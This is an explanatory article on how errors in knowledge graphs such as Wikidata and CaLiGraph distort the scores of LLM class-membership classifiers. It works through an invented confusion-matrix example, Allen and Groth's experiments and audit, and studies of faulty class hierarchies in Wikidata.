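# Knowledge graphs as ground truth for LLM classifiers: how errors in the reference data are counted as errors of the model

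## Scoring a language model against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as short statements in a fixed form, each linking one thing to another. The best-known public one is Wikidata, which volunteers and automated programs build alongside Wikipedia. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text, so it can answer questions in ordinary language. To measure how often an LLM is right, researchers often take facts from a knowledge graph, ask the model about each one, and count a reply as correct when it matches the graph.

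When a language model's output doesn't match the knowledge graph, evaluators usually attribute the mismatch to the model. Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, note that such evaluations treat errors as disagreements about facts, with the graph supplying the facts. But the people and programs that build the graph make mistakes, which lead to errors in the scoring.

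### Triples, classes and extensions

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The textbook chapter *16.1 Knowledge Graphs* compares a triple to a three-word sentence and uses the Canadian footballer Christine Sinclair as an example. In Wikidata, Q262802 stands for Sinclair, P27 for "country of citizenship" and Q16 for Canada, so the triple (Q262802, P27, Q16) records that she is a Canadian citizen. Wikidata uses unique codes because different people can have the same name. In August 2022 it held more than 3,400 triples about Sinclair. Triples that share a subject or object connect to form a network, which is why the collection is called a graph.

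Classification uses two relations. "Instance of" links an entity to a class, and "subclass of" links a narrower class to a broader one. *Property paths*, a page from a tutorial on querying Wikidata, gives the example of *Star Wars: Episode I*, which is an instance of "feature film", a subclass of "film". The movie is therefore a film even without a triple that links it to "film" directly. *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), a draft vocabulary for such data from the web-standards body W3C, states that all instances of a subclass are also instances of the broader class. The subclass relation is transitive, so this holds for a chain of subclasses of any length.

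The extension of a class is the set of its members: the direct ones plus those of all its subclasses, and of their subclasses in turn. Write G for the set of triples in the graph, e for an entity and c for a class. The definition that Allen and Groth (2024) give in *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* then amounts to:

ext(c) = {e : (e, instanceOf, c) ∈ G} ∪ ext(c′) for every c′ with (c′, subClassOf, c) ∈ G

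One line of a Wikidata query collects this set by matching every item that connects to "film" through one "instance of" step and then zero or more "subclass of" steps. The result depends on how editors enter items. According to *Instances and Classes*, another page of the same tutorial, Wikidata normally lists George Lucas as an instance of "human" and records "film director" under a separate relation, "occupation". A query for instances of "film director" would therefore miss him.

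A class is more than a list of its members. The textbook's next chapter, *16.2 Classes and Properties*, distinguishes sets defined by a test that their members pass from sets defined by listing their elements. The class "chair" is defined by a test, since it includes chairs that nobody has built yet and that no list could contain. This matters for scoring because an LLM works from a definition, but its answers are checked against a list.

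### A language model as classifier

A classifier is any procedure that assigns objects to classes. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes the conventional kind, in which an algorithm learns from a training set of objects whose classes are known. It then gives each new object a numerical score and assigns it to the class if the score exceeds a threshold. An LLM classifier takes a definition of the class in ordinary words and a description of the entity, and answers yes or no without needing such a training set.

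Allen and Groth tried the method on Wikidata and on CaLiGraph, a graph that software extracts from Wikipedia. They split the task into two prompts. In the first, they give the model the name and definition of the class and the name and description of the entity, and ask for a written rationale. In the second, they repeat this information, add the rationale, and ask for a decision, "positive" or "negative". The classifier is zero-shot, because the prompts include no worked examples, and chain-of-thought, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Neither prompt includes the graph's own label for the case.

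*When Does Bigger Help?* (2026), a study of whether larger models are better at this sort of work, poses the question differently. In its "term typing" task, the model has to pick the most appropriate class for a term. Yes-or-no questions about one class at a time make the scoring easier to follow.

### Ten bridges

In an invented example, an evaluator draws ten bridges from a knowledge graph to test a language model on the class "suspension bridge", defined as "a bridge whose deck hangs from cables slung between towers". Five of them, A to E, belong to the extension of "suspension bridge". The other five, F to J, belong only to the extension of the broader class "bridge". Allen and Groth found their negative cases the same way. The reference label is the answer the evaluator takes from the graph, which is yes for A to E and no for F to J. The example assumes for now that all ten labels are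 true.

The model answers yes for A, B, C and F, and no for the rest. A confusion matrix sorts the ten cases by label and answer:

| | Reference label: yes | Reference label: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 3 true positives (A, B, C) | 1 false positive (F) |
| **Model: no** | 2 false negatives (D, E) | 4 true negatives (G, H, I, J) |

Four common scores follow from these counts, with TP, FP, FN and TN for the four cells:

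- Accuracy, the share of all answers that match the labels: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 7/10 = 0.70.
- Precision, the share of the model's yes answers that match: TP / (TP + FP) = 3/4 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of the labelled members that the model finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 3/5 = 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6/9 = 0.67.

F1 ignores true negatives. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces this to a 1979 book on information retrieval, where true negatives are the irrelevant documents that a search correctly leaves out. The measure excludes them because there can be any number of them. If the evaluator adds another hundred bridges that are not suspension bridges, and the model rejects every one, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.97 while F1 stays at 0.67. The paper also points out that quite different pairs of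 precision and recall can yield the same F1, and it advises against reporting F1 without the other two.

Researchers often add Cohen's kappa, which is meant to show how far two labellers agree beyond what chance alone would produce.

### One false label

Hand and colleagues label the columns of their matrix "true class". An evaluator who scores a model against a knowledge graph (KG) uses the graph's label in place of the true class. Allen and Groth do this explicitly, reporting their classifier's performance "assuming the KG as ground truth". The substitution doesn't affect the scores as long as every label is true.

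The labels in a knowledge graph are sometimes wrong. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for extending class hierarchies. Its developers tried to constrain an LLM's output with Wikidata's "instance of" relation but found many inconsistencies and wrong types. Paulheim's survey *Knowledge Graph Refinement* describes large graphs in general as a trade-off between completeness and correctness.

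One of the ten labels might be false. For example, Bridge F might be a suspension bridge even though nobody has entered the triple that would place it in that class. If the model answers yes because the description mentions a deck hanging from cables, the matrix counts that correct answer as a false positive.

Suppose instead that F's label is true and the missing triple belongs to bridge J. The model wrongly answered no for J, but the matrix counts that answer as a true negative.

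| | Score against the graph | True score if F's label is false | True score if J's label is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In both cases, the graph is missing a single triple. This makes the model look worse than it is if its answer is right, and better if it shares the graph's mistake. The evaluator sees the same four figures in the left-hand column whichever label is false, and would see them even if all ten labels were true, so the error can't be detected from the matrix.

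A graph can also list an entity that does not belong in the class. If bridge D is not a suspension bridge, the model's "no" was correct, but the matrix counts it as a false negative. If bridge A is the one wrongly listed, the matrix counts the model's incorrect "yes" as a true positive.

Three things therefore need to be kept apart: whether the entity truly belongs to the class, what label the graph gives it, and what the model answers. Each can be yes or no, which makes eight combinations. The confusion matrix compares only the label with the answer and has only four cells, so each cell can hold two kinds of case:

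| Label | Answer | Cell | If the label is true | If the label is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true positive | model right | model wrong |
| no | yes | false positive | model wrong | model right |
| yes | no | false negative | model wrong | model right |
| no | no | true negative | model right | model wrong |

A reference error is a false label, whatever the model answers. A disagreement is a case where the label and the answer differ, whichever is correct. A shared error is a case where they agree and are both wrong. As usual, a false positive is a yes answer where the label is no, and a false negative is a no answer where the label is yes. Both terms compare the answer with the label, which for bridge F gives a different result from comparing it with the truth.

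### Why graphs serve as answer keys

Evaluators accept this risk because having experts label thousands of test cases by hand is slow and expensive. Allen and Groth note that human review of the graphs themselves is also expensive. A knowledge graph provides a large supply of existing labels. BigDATAwire (2025) put Wikidata at about 116 million items and 16 billion triples.

Programs can also use the labels without further processing. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) uses DBpedia, a graph of about 16.9 million triples built from Wikipedia. For each model, it uses 2,000 randomly drawn triples as true statements and another 2,000 automatically generated triples as false ones. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how often models make things up, uses an LLM to turn graph entries into plain sentences, called "golden facts". Another LLM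 then checks whether a model's answer states, contradicts or omits each fact.

Some benchmarks are more selective about the facts they include. *MAPLE* (2026), which tests what models know, uses triples extracted from a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia, with their entities and relations matched to Wikidata. It includes only triples with a single possible answer, because a model could otherwise be marked wrong for giving another valid answer. After all the filters, 1,303 of 3,254 candidates remained.

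Christen and colleagues name two decisions that draw on such scores: whether a method is good enough for some purpose, and which of several competing methods to choose. For class membership, "good enough" may mean that a team uses a model's labels in its own data. *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), a paper on predicting missing triples, used an LLM to assign classes to the entities of a graph and reused those labels in training and evaluation. It cited an accuracy of 98.03% on a sample of 3,000 entities as evidence that the labels were reliable. The reference for that figure was another LLM's judgment instead of a graph, but the figure served the same purpose and was only as reliable as that judgment.

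A few wrong labels can also change which of two closely matched methods scores higher. Suppose a second model gives the same answers on the ten bridges as the one above, except that it answers no for F. The second model scores higher against the graph, with an accuracy of 0.80 versus 0.70 and an F1 of 0.75 versus 0.67. If F really is a suspension bridge, the original model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.80, the second model has 0.70 and 0.67, and an evaluator who relied on the graph would have picked the worse model.

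## An experiment on Wikidata and CaLiGraph

In February 2024, Allen and Groth asked seven language models about roughly 1,500 entity-class pairs from two knowledge graphs and compared the answers with the class memberships recorded in the graphs. They wanted to find mistakes in the graphs, since a model's disagreement with a graph might show its maintainers where to look. This would work only if the models agreed with the graphs most of the time and some of the remaining disagreements came from errors in the graphs. After the scoring, one of the researchers went through the best model's supposed errors and assigned a cause to each.

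### Classes, entities and descriptions

Wikidata represents similar things in different ways because its contributors work independently. CaLiGraph is more uniform because a single piece of software generates it. Allen and Groth drew 20 classes at random from Wikidata and 19 from CaLiGraph. For each class, they selected 20 members as positive cases and up to 20 negative cases, which belonged to one of its superclasses but not to the class itself. The sample therefore had at most 800 cases from Wikidata and 760 from CaLiGraph. A few superclasses had fewer than 20 entities that could serve as negative cases.

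Drawing non-members from a superclass makes the test harder, because they resemble the members. It can also put a true member among the negatives if its triple is missing from the graph. About half of the cases are members, a much higher share than a model would encounter if it searched a whole graph for members of one class.

For Wikidata, Allen and Groth described each class and entity to the models using the summary of the matching Wikipedia page. The models therefore applied Wikipedia's definition of a class, while the list of its members came from Wikidata's editors, who may have had a slightly different class in mind. Some entity descriptions contained only the entity's name.

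Another language model, gpt-4-1106-preview, wrote CaLiGraph's descriptions from up to 20 triples about each class or entity. This limit sometimes excluded relevant facts. The query that fetched the triples can also return an entity's class memberships, and Allen and Groth mention no step that removed them. A description could therefore have revealed the reference label, which would have raised agreement with CaLiGraph.

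### The wording of the prompts

Allen and Groth wrote the two prompts by hand and revised them between June and October 2023. *Conceptual engineering using large language models* (Allen, 2023) gives the wording used that October in an earlier experiment of the same design. The 2024 experiment probably used the same templates.

The first prompt tells the model to "provide an argument for the assertion that" the entity belongs to the class, using only the information supplied. This request is one-sided, although GPT-4 sometimes replied that no such argument could be made. The second prompt asks for the decision and tells the model to answer "negative" if there is not enough information to be sure.

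A model that follows this last rule answers no when a description contains too little information to settle the question. That answer counts as a true negative if the reference label is no and as a false negative if the label is yes. Gaps in the descriptions therefore lower recall and can also raise the number of true negatives.

### Seven models and their scores

Two of the models came from OpenAI, two from Google, two from Mistral AI and one from Meta. Allen and Groth ran all of them at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time. The runs took four days and cost about $225.

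| Model | Accuracy, Wikidata | Accuracy, CaLiGraph | AUC, Wikidata | AUC, CaLiGraph | F1, Wikidata | F1, CaLiGraph | Kappa, Wikidata | Kappa, CaLiGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 0.830 | 0.900 | 0.830 | 0.893 | 0.823 | 0.889 | 0.660 | 0.788 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.726 | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.774 | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.454 | 0.547 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.697 | 0.893 | 0.696 | 0.884 | 0.654 | 0.874 | 0.393 | 0.767 |
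| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.671 | 0.812 | 0.671 | 0.803 | 0.620 | 0.779 | 0.342 | 0.605 |
| gemma-2b-it | 0.674 | 0.563 | 0.670 | 0.543 | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.330 | 0.090 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.627 | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.833 | 0.547 | 0.815 | 0.255 | 0.665 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat-hf | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.616 | 0.625 | 0.569 | 0.558 | 0.239 | 0.252 |

AUC stands for "area under the curve". For a classifier that outputs only yes or no, it equals the average of the share of members the classifier accepts and the share of non-members it rejects.

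GPT-4 came first on both graphs, but the order of the other models by kappa depended on the graph. On Wikidata, gemma-7b-it was second and gpt-3.5-turbo was sixth of seven, while on CaLiGraph gpt-3.5-turbo was third and gemma-7b-it was fifth. An evaluator looking for a cheaper model than GPT-4 would therefore have chosen differently depending on the graph. Six of the seven models had a higher accuracy on CaLiGraph. The scores can't show whether this is because CaLiGraph's labels are better, because its classes are easier, or because a language model wrote its descriptions.

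Allen and Groth conclude from the kappa values that one model was in "moderate agreement" with Wikidata and four with CaLiGraph. These are the models with a kappa above 0.6. Allen and Groth therefore answer yes to their first question, whether such classifiers can align well with a knowledge graph.

All seven models have a lower F1 than accuracy on both graphs. When a sample has equal numbers of members and non-members, this happens if a model rejects members more often than it accepts non-members. This suggests that the models leaned towards "no", as one would expect from the rule about insufficient information.

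### Rebuilding the Wikidata matrix

Allen and Groth do not print a confusion matrix for GPT-4, but their figures are enough to rebuild the one for Wikidata. They count 136 disagreements, made up of 90 false negatives and 46 false positives. An accuracy of 0.830 means that 17% of the answers disagreed with the labels, and 136 is 17% of 800, the full sample of 400 members and 400 non-members. Subtracting the disagreements from each half gives the other two cells:

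| | Reference label: yes | Reference label: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | about 310 true positives | 46 false positives |
| **Model: no** | 90 false negatives | about 354 true negatives |

Precision is then 310/356 = 0.87 and recall 310/400 = 0.78. Most of the entities that GPT-4 classified as members are also listed as members in Wikidata, but GPT-4 rejected more than a fifth of the entities that Wikidata lists as members. A few cases may be missing, so the two larger counts are approximate. Accuracy and AUC differ slightly on Wikidata for some of the other models, which could not happen if every class had contributed exactly 20 answers about members and 20 about non-members.

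This reading assumes that "false negative" has its usual meaning, an entity labelled as a member that the model rejects. Allen and Groth's printed algorithm swaps the terms, counting rejected members as false positives and accepted non-members as false negatives. If the published counts followed the algorithm, GPT-4 would have rejected only 46 members and accepted 90 non-members, so its tendency would be to accept entities too readily, not to reject them.

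Accuracy and kappa are the same under both readings, but F1 is not:

- With the usual naming, there are 310 true positives, and F1 is 620/756 = 0.820.
- With the names swapped, there are 354 true positives, and F1 is 708/844 = 0.839.

The table gives 0.823, much closer to the first figure. The same calculation for CaLiGraph, where GPT-4 had 50 false negatives and 27 false positives, gives 0.896 with the usual naming and 0.902 with the names swapped. The table's 0.889 is again closer to the usual naming, though the difference is too small to prove much. *Conceptual engineering using large language models* contains the same swapped algorithm, but its list of individual errors correctly marks an object that Wikidata classed as a planet and GPT-4 rejected as a false negative. A caption elsewhere in the paper calls the same case a false positive. The swap is therefore most likely a mistake in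 the printed algorithm that did not affect the counts.

The small remaining gap between 0.820 and 0.823 probably arises because the published scores are averages over the classes. Allen and Groth computed a separate matrix for each class, and in such an average a class with only a few non-members would count as much as one with all 20. There is also a small gap on CaLiGraph, where 77 disagreements among at most 760 cases would give an accuracy of no more than 683/760 = 0.899, but the published figure is 0.900.

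The abstract also differs from the paper's own table. It gives GPT-4's "macro-averaged F1-score" as 0.830 on Wikidata and 0.893 on CaLiGraph, but the table's F1 column has 0.823 and 0.889. The abstract's figures match the AUC column. They could be averages of two F1 scores, one for the yes answers and one for the no answers, since "macro-averaged" can mean this. On the rebuilt Wikidata matrix that average is 0.829, very close to the abstract's figure. Copying from the wrong column is still the simpler explanation because it accounts for both numbers exactly. The version that Allen and Groth published with Springer in 2025 has the same figures in its abstract. The differences are less than 0.01 and change none of the conclusions, but the table's figures are the right ones to compare with another model's F1.

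### The audit of GPT-4's 213 disagreements

GPT-4 disagreed with Wikidata 136 times and with CaLiGraph 77 times. One of the two authors acted as adjudicator for all 213 cases. The adjudicator read the description that the model had received, decided whether the entity belonged to the class, and chose one of four causes:

- Missing data: the description lacked the information needed for a decision.
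- Missing relation: the entity belongs to the class, but the graph does not list it.
- Incorrect relation: the graph lists the entity, but it does not belong.
- Incorrect reasoning: the model made the mistake.

CaLiGraph did not list Iosif Nemes under "Romania international rugby union player", which is an example of a missing relation. An example of an incorrect relation comes from the 2023 planet experiment. Wikidata listed the object 2MASS J03552337+1133437 as a planet, but its description identified it as a brown dwarf, so GPT-4 rejected it.

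| Cause | Wikidata | CaLiGraph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 34 | 28 | 62 (29.1%) |
| Missing relation | 15 | 19 | 34 (16.0%) |
| Incorrect relation | 33 | 20 | 53 (24.9%) |
| Incorrect reasoning | 54 | 10 | 64 (30.0%) |
| All disagreements | 136 | 77 | 213 |
| **Blamed on the graph** | **48 (35.3%)** | **39 (50.6%)** | **87 (40.8%)** |
| 95% confidence interval | 28% to 44% | 40% to 62% | 34% to 48% |

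The graph's share is the sum of the missing and incorrect relations. Allen and Groth give this total as 40.9%, apparently because they added two rounded percentages. The confidence intervals, which are not in the paper, show how far the shares could vary by chance in samples of this size. They are calculated as if the 213 cases were independent, but the cases come from only 39 classes, and a class can produce many similar disagreements if its Wikipedia definition does not match the way editors use it. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and the intervals also leave out any mistakes by the adjudicator. Even if the cases were independent, the 15-point difference between the two graphs would only just be distinguishable from chance.

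On these figures, about two in five of GPT-4's apparent errors were errors in the knowledge graph, and fewer than a third were faults in the model's reasoning. On Wikidata, the adjudicator attributed 54 apparent errors to the model and 48 to the graph, whereas on CaLiGraph the counts were 10 and 39.

Neither the model nor the graphs are at fault in the 62 cases of missing data. These arose because Allen and Groth supplied a description that was only a name or that left out the relevant triples. A benchmark that counts them as model errors is partly measuring how well the descriptions were prepared. Excluding these cases, the graphs account for 87 of 151 disagreements, or 58%.

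When GPT-4 and the knowledge graph disagree, a missing relation can only produce a false positive, and an incorrect relation can only produce a false negative. If the adjudicator applied the categories this way, missing relations explain 15 of GPT-4's 46 false positives on Wikidata and 19 of its 27 on CaLiGraph. In that case, GPT-4 was usually right when it assigned an entity to a class and CaLiGraph did not.

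The adjudicator's yes-or-no decisions provide a check on these counts, and the two do not fully agree. Allen and Groth report the adjudicator's agreement with each side as kappa values, which for CaLiGraph are -0.295 with the graph and 0.198 with the model. Given 50 false negatives and 27 false positives, both values are possible only if the adjudicator sided with the model on all 27 false positives and 13 of the 50 false negatives. The adjudicator therefore thought that 13 entities did not belong where CaLiGraph had put them, yet the audit attributes 20 disagreements to incorrect relations. At least seven of those attributions must conflict with the adjudicator's own decisions. For Wikidata, the kappa values imply that the adjudicator sided with the graph in about 62% of the disagreements, close to the 65% that the audit did not attribute to errors in the graph.

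Allen and Groth's repository, *Code and data for experiments on the evaluation of class membership relations*, contains the models' answers, the annotated spreadsheets and instructions for repeating the audit. The adjudicator adds four columns to a spreadsheet of errors and marks exactly one of them as true in each row. Each error is therefore assigned a single cause, though some may have two, such as a thin description that the model also misread. Because of a copying error in the instructions, the fourth column, "incorrect reasoning", has the same criterion as the first, which is that the error is due to missing data in the description. Anyone repeating the audit would therefore have to decide which errors to attribute to the model's reasoning.

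The fourth column, "incorrect reasoning", also appears to combine two causes, since Allen and Groth speak of five causes but tabulate four. One is hallucination, where the model makes up a fact, and the other is misinterpretation of the class definition or the description. A made-up fact is plainly the model's mistake, but a supposed misinterpretation may not be, because the model may have read a definition in a defensible way that differs from the adjudicator's. The published totals do not show how many of the 64 cases were of each kind.

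The adjudicator worked from the same descriptions as the model, so the audit shows whether the description supports the model or the graph. If a Wikipedia summary is wrong or out of date, it can mislead both the model and the adjudicator, and the audit will count a correct graph as wrong. A second adjudicator with access to other sources could have caught some of these cases, but the only adjudicator was the person who had designed the method under test.

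### Limitations that Allen and Groth name

Allen and Groth suggest recruiting more reviewers through crowdsourcing, which would also allow a larger audit. They propose checking the true positives and true negatives as well. Their audit covered only the cases in which GPT-4 and the graph differed, so it could not find errors that the two shared, and correcting the 87 labels would not by itself give the model's true score. They did not assess whether the rationales were sound or whether the model's decisions followed from them.

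The experiment did not test whether the models had seen Wikidata or CaLiGraph during training. This matters for the scores because a model that has memorised a graph can repeat its labels without applying the definition. If a memorised label is false, the model and the graph share the error.

The results also don't show whether using one GPT-4 model to write CaLiGraph's descriptions favored some models over others. The scores show no obvious advantage for the other GPT-4 model. Mixtral, from Mistral AI, trailed it in accuracy by 0.13 on Wikidata but came within 0.01 of it on CaLiGraph. Finally, the results may not carry over to specialist graphs, such as those biologists use, because Wikidata and CaLiGraph both cover general knowledge and get their content from volunteers, directly or through Wikipedia.

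### Earlier and later experiments

The 2023 experiment also used GPT-4, and the model scored higher. Allen tested two concepts, "planet" and "woman", with three published definitions of each and 100 Wikidata entities per concept. Kappa ranged from 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.66 for the 20 random classes tested in 2024. Allen attributed two thirds of the errors (12 of 18) to Wikidata, compared with about a third in the later audit.

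Those 12 errors involve only six entities, however, because the same entity could count once under each definition. One of them, a distant solar system object called 2010 GB174, appears three times. Allen attributed the disagreement to Wikidata under the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of "planet", and to the model under two definitions from the International Astronomical Union. The graph's label for the object was the same under all three, so whether Allen attributed the error to the graph or the model depended on the definition.

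In July 2024, Allen and Groth ran the closest thing to a repetition of the earlier 2024 experiment. They took 250 Wikidata triples from T-REx, a dataset that matches triples to Wikipedia abstracts, gave each triple and its abstract to nine models, and asked whether the triple was true. All 250 were in Wikidata, so the reference label was always yes and every disagreement counted as a false negative. The models rejected between 10.4% (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) and 50.4% (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) of the triples.

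The version of GPT-4 from the February experiment rejected 33 of the 250 triples (13.2%). In February it had rejected 90 of 400 class memberships (22.5%). The two rates are not directly comparable, because the triples covered many kinds of relation and T-REx had already matched each one to a relevant text. Better descriptions alone might explain the lower rate. This time a language model reviewed the disagreements for cases where GPT-4 and the knowledge graph used a word in different senses, and no person checked its findings.

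Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, still cites the 2024 result to support a system in which a language model points out possible contradictions in an expert's statements and the expert decides whether they are real. However, the scores come from models that their makers have since replaced. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the 64 reasoning errors, but it would still disagree with the graph wherever it was right and the label was false. Unless editors have since corrected the labels, the graph would then account for a larger share of the disagreements than the 41% found in 2024.

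## How a graph's labels come to be wrong, or to mean something else

The adjudicator in Allen and Groth's 2024 audit recorded whether a class membership was missing or false, but not how the error arose. The cause matters to an evaluator because an editor who wrongly links two classes can create thousands of false labels at once, whereas leaving one rugby player out of a class creates only one. Some labels are neither true nor false until someone decides what the class name means.

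### Facts that nobody has entered

Most knowledge graphs cannot record that a statement is false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small graph about Marie Curie. The graph lists her Polish citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Physics but omits her Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also has no triple for Australian citizenship, so the answer to whether she was an Australian citizen depends on how the reader treats missing triples.

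Under the closed-world assumption, every statement missing from the graph is false, so the answer is no. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, so the answer is unknown. Write G for the graph, t for a triple and G* for an ideal graph that contains every true statement about the subject:

- Closed world: if t ∉ G, then t ∉ G*.
- Open world: if t ∉ G, then t may or may not be in G*.

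The paper that introduced the terms "closed world" and "open world", quoted in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024), describes closed-world answers as the result of "failure to find a proof". The closed-world assumption gives the right answer about Australia but the wrong one about the chemistry prize. It suits a company database that lists every employee, as Razniewski and colleagues note, but most large graphs built from the web, including Wikidata, use the open-world assumption. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) states that Wikidata is not designed to be complete and that editors can add missing facts at any time.

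A classification test needs cases labelled "no", but the open-world assumption never allows that answer. An evaluator who labels every unlisted entity "no" is making the closed-world assumption, which the graph's builders don't make.

How many of those labels are false depends on where the evaluator looks for non-members. Suppose that a class has N true members, that the graph lists n of them and no false ones, and that the evaluator draws non-members at random from a superclass with M entities. The expected share of true members among the supposed non-members is then:

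(N − n) / (M − n)

If a graph lists only 60 of the 100 suspension bridges in a superclass of 1,000 bridges, the other 40 are among the 940 entities that an evaluator can draw as non-members, so about 4% of the "no" labels are false. With a narrower superclass of 200 similar bridges that includes the same 100, the share is 40/140, or 29%. The share is close to zero if the evaluator draws from a million entities of every kind, but most of the non-members are then things like people, towns and beetles, which any model can reject. The risk of false "no" labels in Allen and Groth's 2024 sampling therefore depends partly on how narrow each superclass was.

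Instead of relying on gaps in the graph, an evaluator could use disjointness statements, which declare that two classes have no members in common. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) notes that these statements supply the negative information that graphs otherwise lack. It reports 7,027 disjoint pairs of classes in Wikidata in the summer of 2024, but most of the statements that produce these pairs concern very specific classes such as "first Monday of the month". The few broad statements, such as the one separating abstract entities from concrete objects, again yield non-members that are too easy to reject.

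A graph may lack a link between two entities, or lack an entity altogether. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, compared answers from Wikipedia's tables with answers from Wikidata. Wikidata had entries for the television series *Decoupled* and its director, Hardik Mehta, but no triple connecting them. It had no entry for Angie Barker, who appears on Wikipedia's page about a sports hall of fame. A missing triple can produce a false label, whereas an evaluator who samples from the graph will never draw a missing entity, so the test over-represents people and things that editors have already documented.

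Coverage also varies by relation. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) checked 76 statements from a language model against Wikidata. Wikidata confirmed 11 of the 12 birth years but none of the nine statements about who had influenced whom, because it records few influences. Under the closed-world assumption, the model would have scored zero on that relation.

When a true membership is missing from the graph, as with bridges F and J, a correct "yes" counts as a false positive and a wrong "no" counts as a true negative. A test that uses only triples from the graph avoids both outcomes, since all its labels are "yes", but it can't show whether a model says "yes" too often.

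### False memberships and the links that spread them

An editor can put a single entity in the wrong class, as with the brown dwarf that Wikidata listed as a planet. A wrong link between two classes does more damage, because a false triple (c′, subClassOf, c) adds every member of c′ and of all the classes below it to the extension of c.

Doğan and Patel-Schneider found that Wikidata had "linguistic rights activist" as a subclass of "social movement". Anyone listed as a linguistic rights activist therefore counted as a social movement. If a model were tested on that class, each activist it correctly rejected would be scored as a false negative.

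The false link may be several steps away from the entity. *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (Peng, Bonald and Alam, 2024) traced a path from "city" through "spatial entity" and "geometric object" to "mathematical object", which made Paris a mathematical object. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports that films still fell under "condition" in the 9 May 2026 version of Wikidata. The error was a link from "video work", which is a kind of work, to "video recording", which Wikidata describes as a technique. Sometimes no single link looks wrong. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald accept that a book is a communications medium but doubt that it belongs under "state", where the chain eventually leads.

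Most class memberships in Wikidata depend on such chains. Peng and colleagues calculate that an entity falls under 46.8 classes on average, but *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) reports only about one "instance of" triple per entity. For nearly all the other classes, no editor decided that this particular entity belonged.

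Doğan and Patel-Schneider measured how far a few mistakes can spread. They searched for classes and entities that fell under two classes declared disjoint, and found about 10 million violations in August 2024. They then traced each conflict to the most general class where it began, which they call a "culprit". The 14,480 culprits accounted for an average of 687 violations each, though the number varied widely. More than 10,600 of the culprits were kinds of gene. Editors had placed "gene" under "abstract entity", as a sequence of information, while many of its subclasses also fell under "concrete object", as molecules. Removing one faulty connection above "gene" would resolve the conflicts for all these gene culprits.

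Some of the 10 million violations come from a wrong disjointness statement rather than a false membership. For example, editors had divided "vehicle" into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, which left no proper place for a seaplane. The search also can't find a false membership if nobody has declared the relevant classes disjoint.

The main consequence for an evaluator is that false labels come in clusters. In a test with 20 classes and 20 members from each, one bad link could make all 20 positive labels for a class false, or 5% of the positive labels in the whole test. A bad link above the class being tested has a different effect. If it placed "city" under "mathematical object", and an evaluator drew non-members of "city" from that broader class, they might include triangles. Those "no" labels would be true, but too easy to test the model.

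Editors also confuse "instance of" with "subclass of". The standard query for a class's members begins with an "instance of" step, so it misses any entity that an editor has linked to the class only by "subclass of".

### How often Wikidata's classes are wrong

Recent studies of Wikidata count structural faults, which are easier to find by program than false memberships. Zhao and Takeda drew five samples of 100 entities from each of six subject areas and checked whether the entities' links kept classes strictly apart from instances. Peng and colleagues looked at type constraints, which are rules about which classes a relation may connect. They also built a cleaned version of Wikidata and reported how much they had to leave out. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites an estimate by Santos and colleagues of how many statements lack a qualifier that Wikidata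 requires when a relation has several values.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Takeda, July 2024 data | Entities whose links mix up classes and instances | At least 40% in most subject areas, 80% to nearly 100% in some |
| Doğan and Patel-Schneider, August 2024 data | Violations of disjointness | About 10 million |
| Peng and colleagues, May 2026 data | Violations of type constraints | About 6 million |
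| Peng and colleagues, May 2026 data | Facts left out because of missing or incorrect types | 7% of about 450 million |
| *Traceable LLM-based validation*, citing a 2024 estimate | Statements with several values and no required qualifier | 0.24%, or over a million |

The results range from a fraction of a percent to nearly all entities because the studies count different things. None of them measures how often an entity is put in a class it doesn't belong to. Hydrogen, for example, breaks Zhao and Takeda's strict rule because it is both an instance of "chemical element" and a subclass of "energetic material", yet an evaluator could defend both labels. Zhao and Takeda warn that their rules treat every surplus link as an error and do not show how much of Wikidata is reliable. Many of the 6 million constraint violations are also true facts that break an incomplete rule. For example, Wikidata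 lists the film *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, an animal, but its rule for "notable work" did not allow for individual animals.

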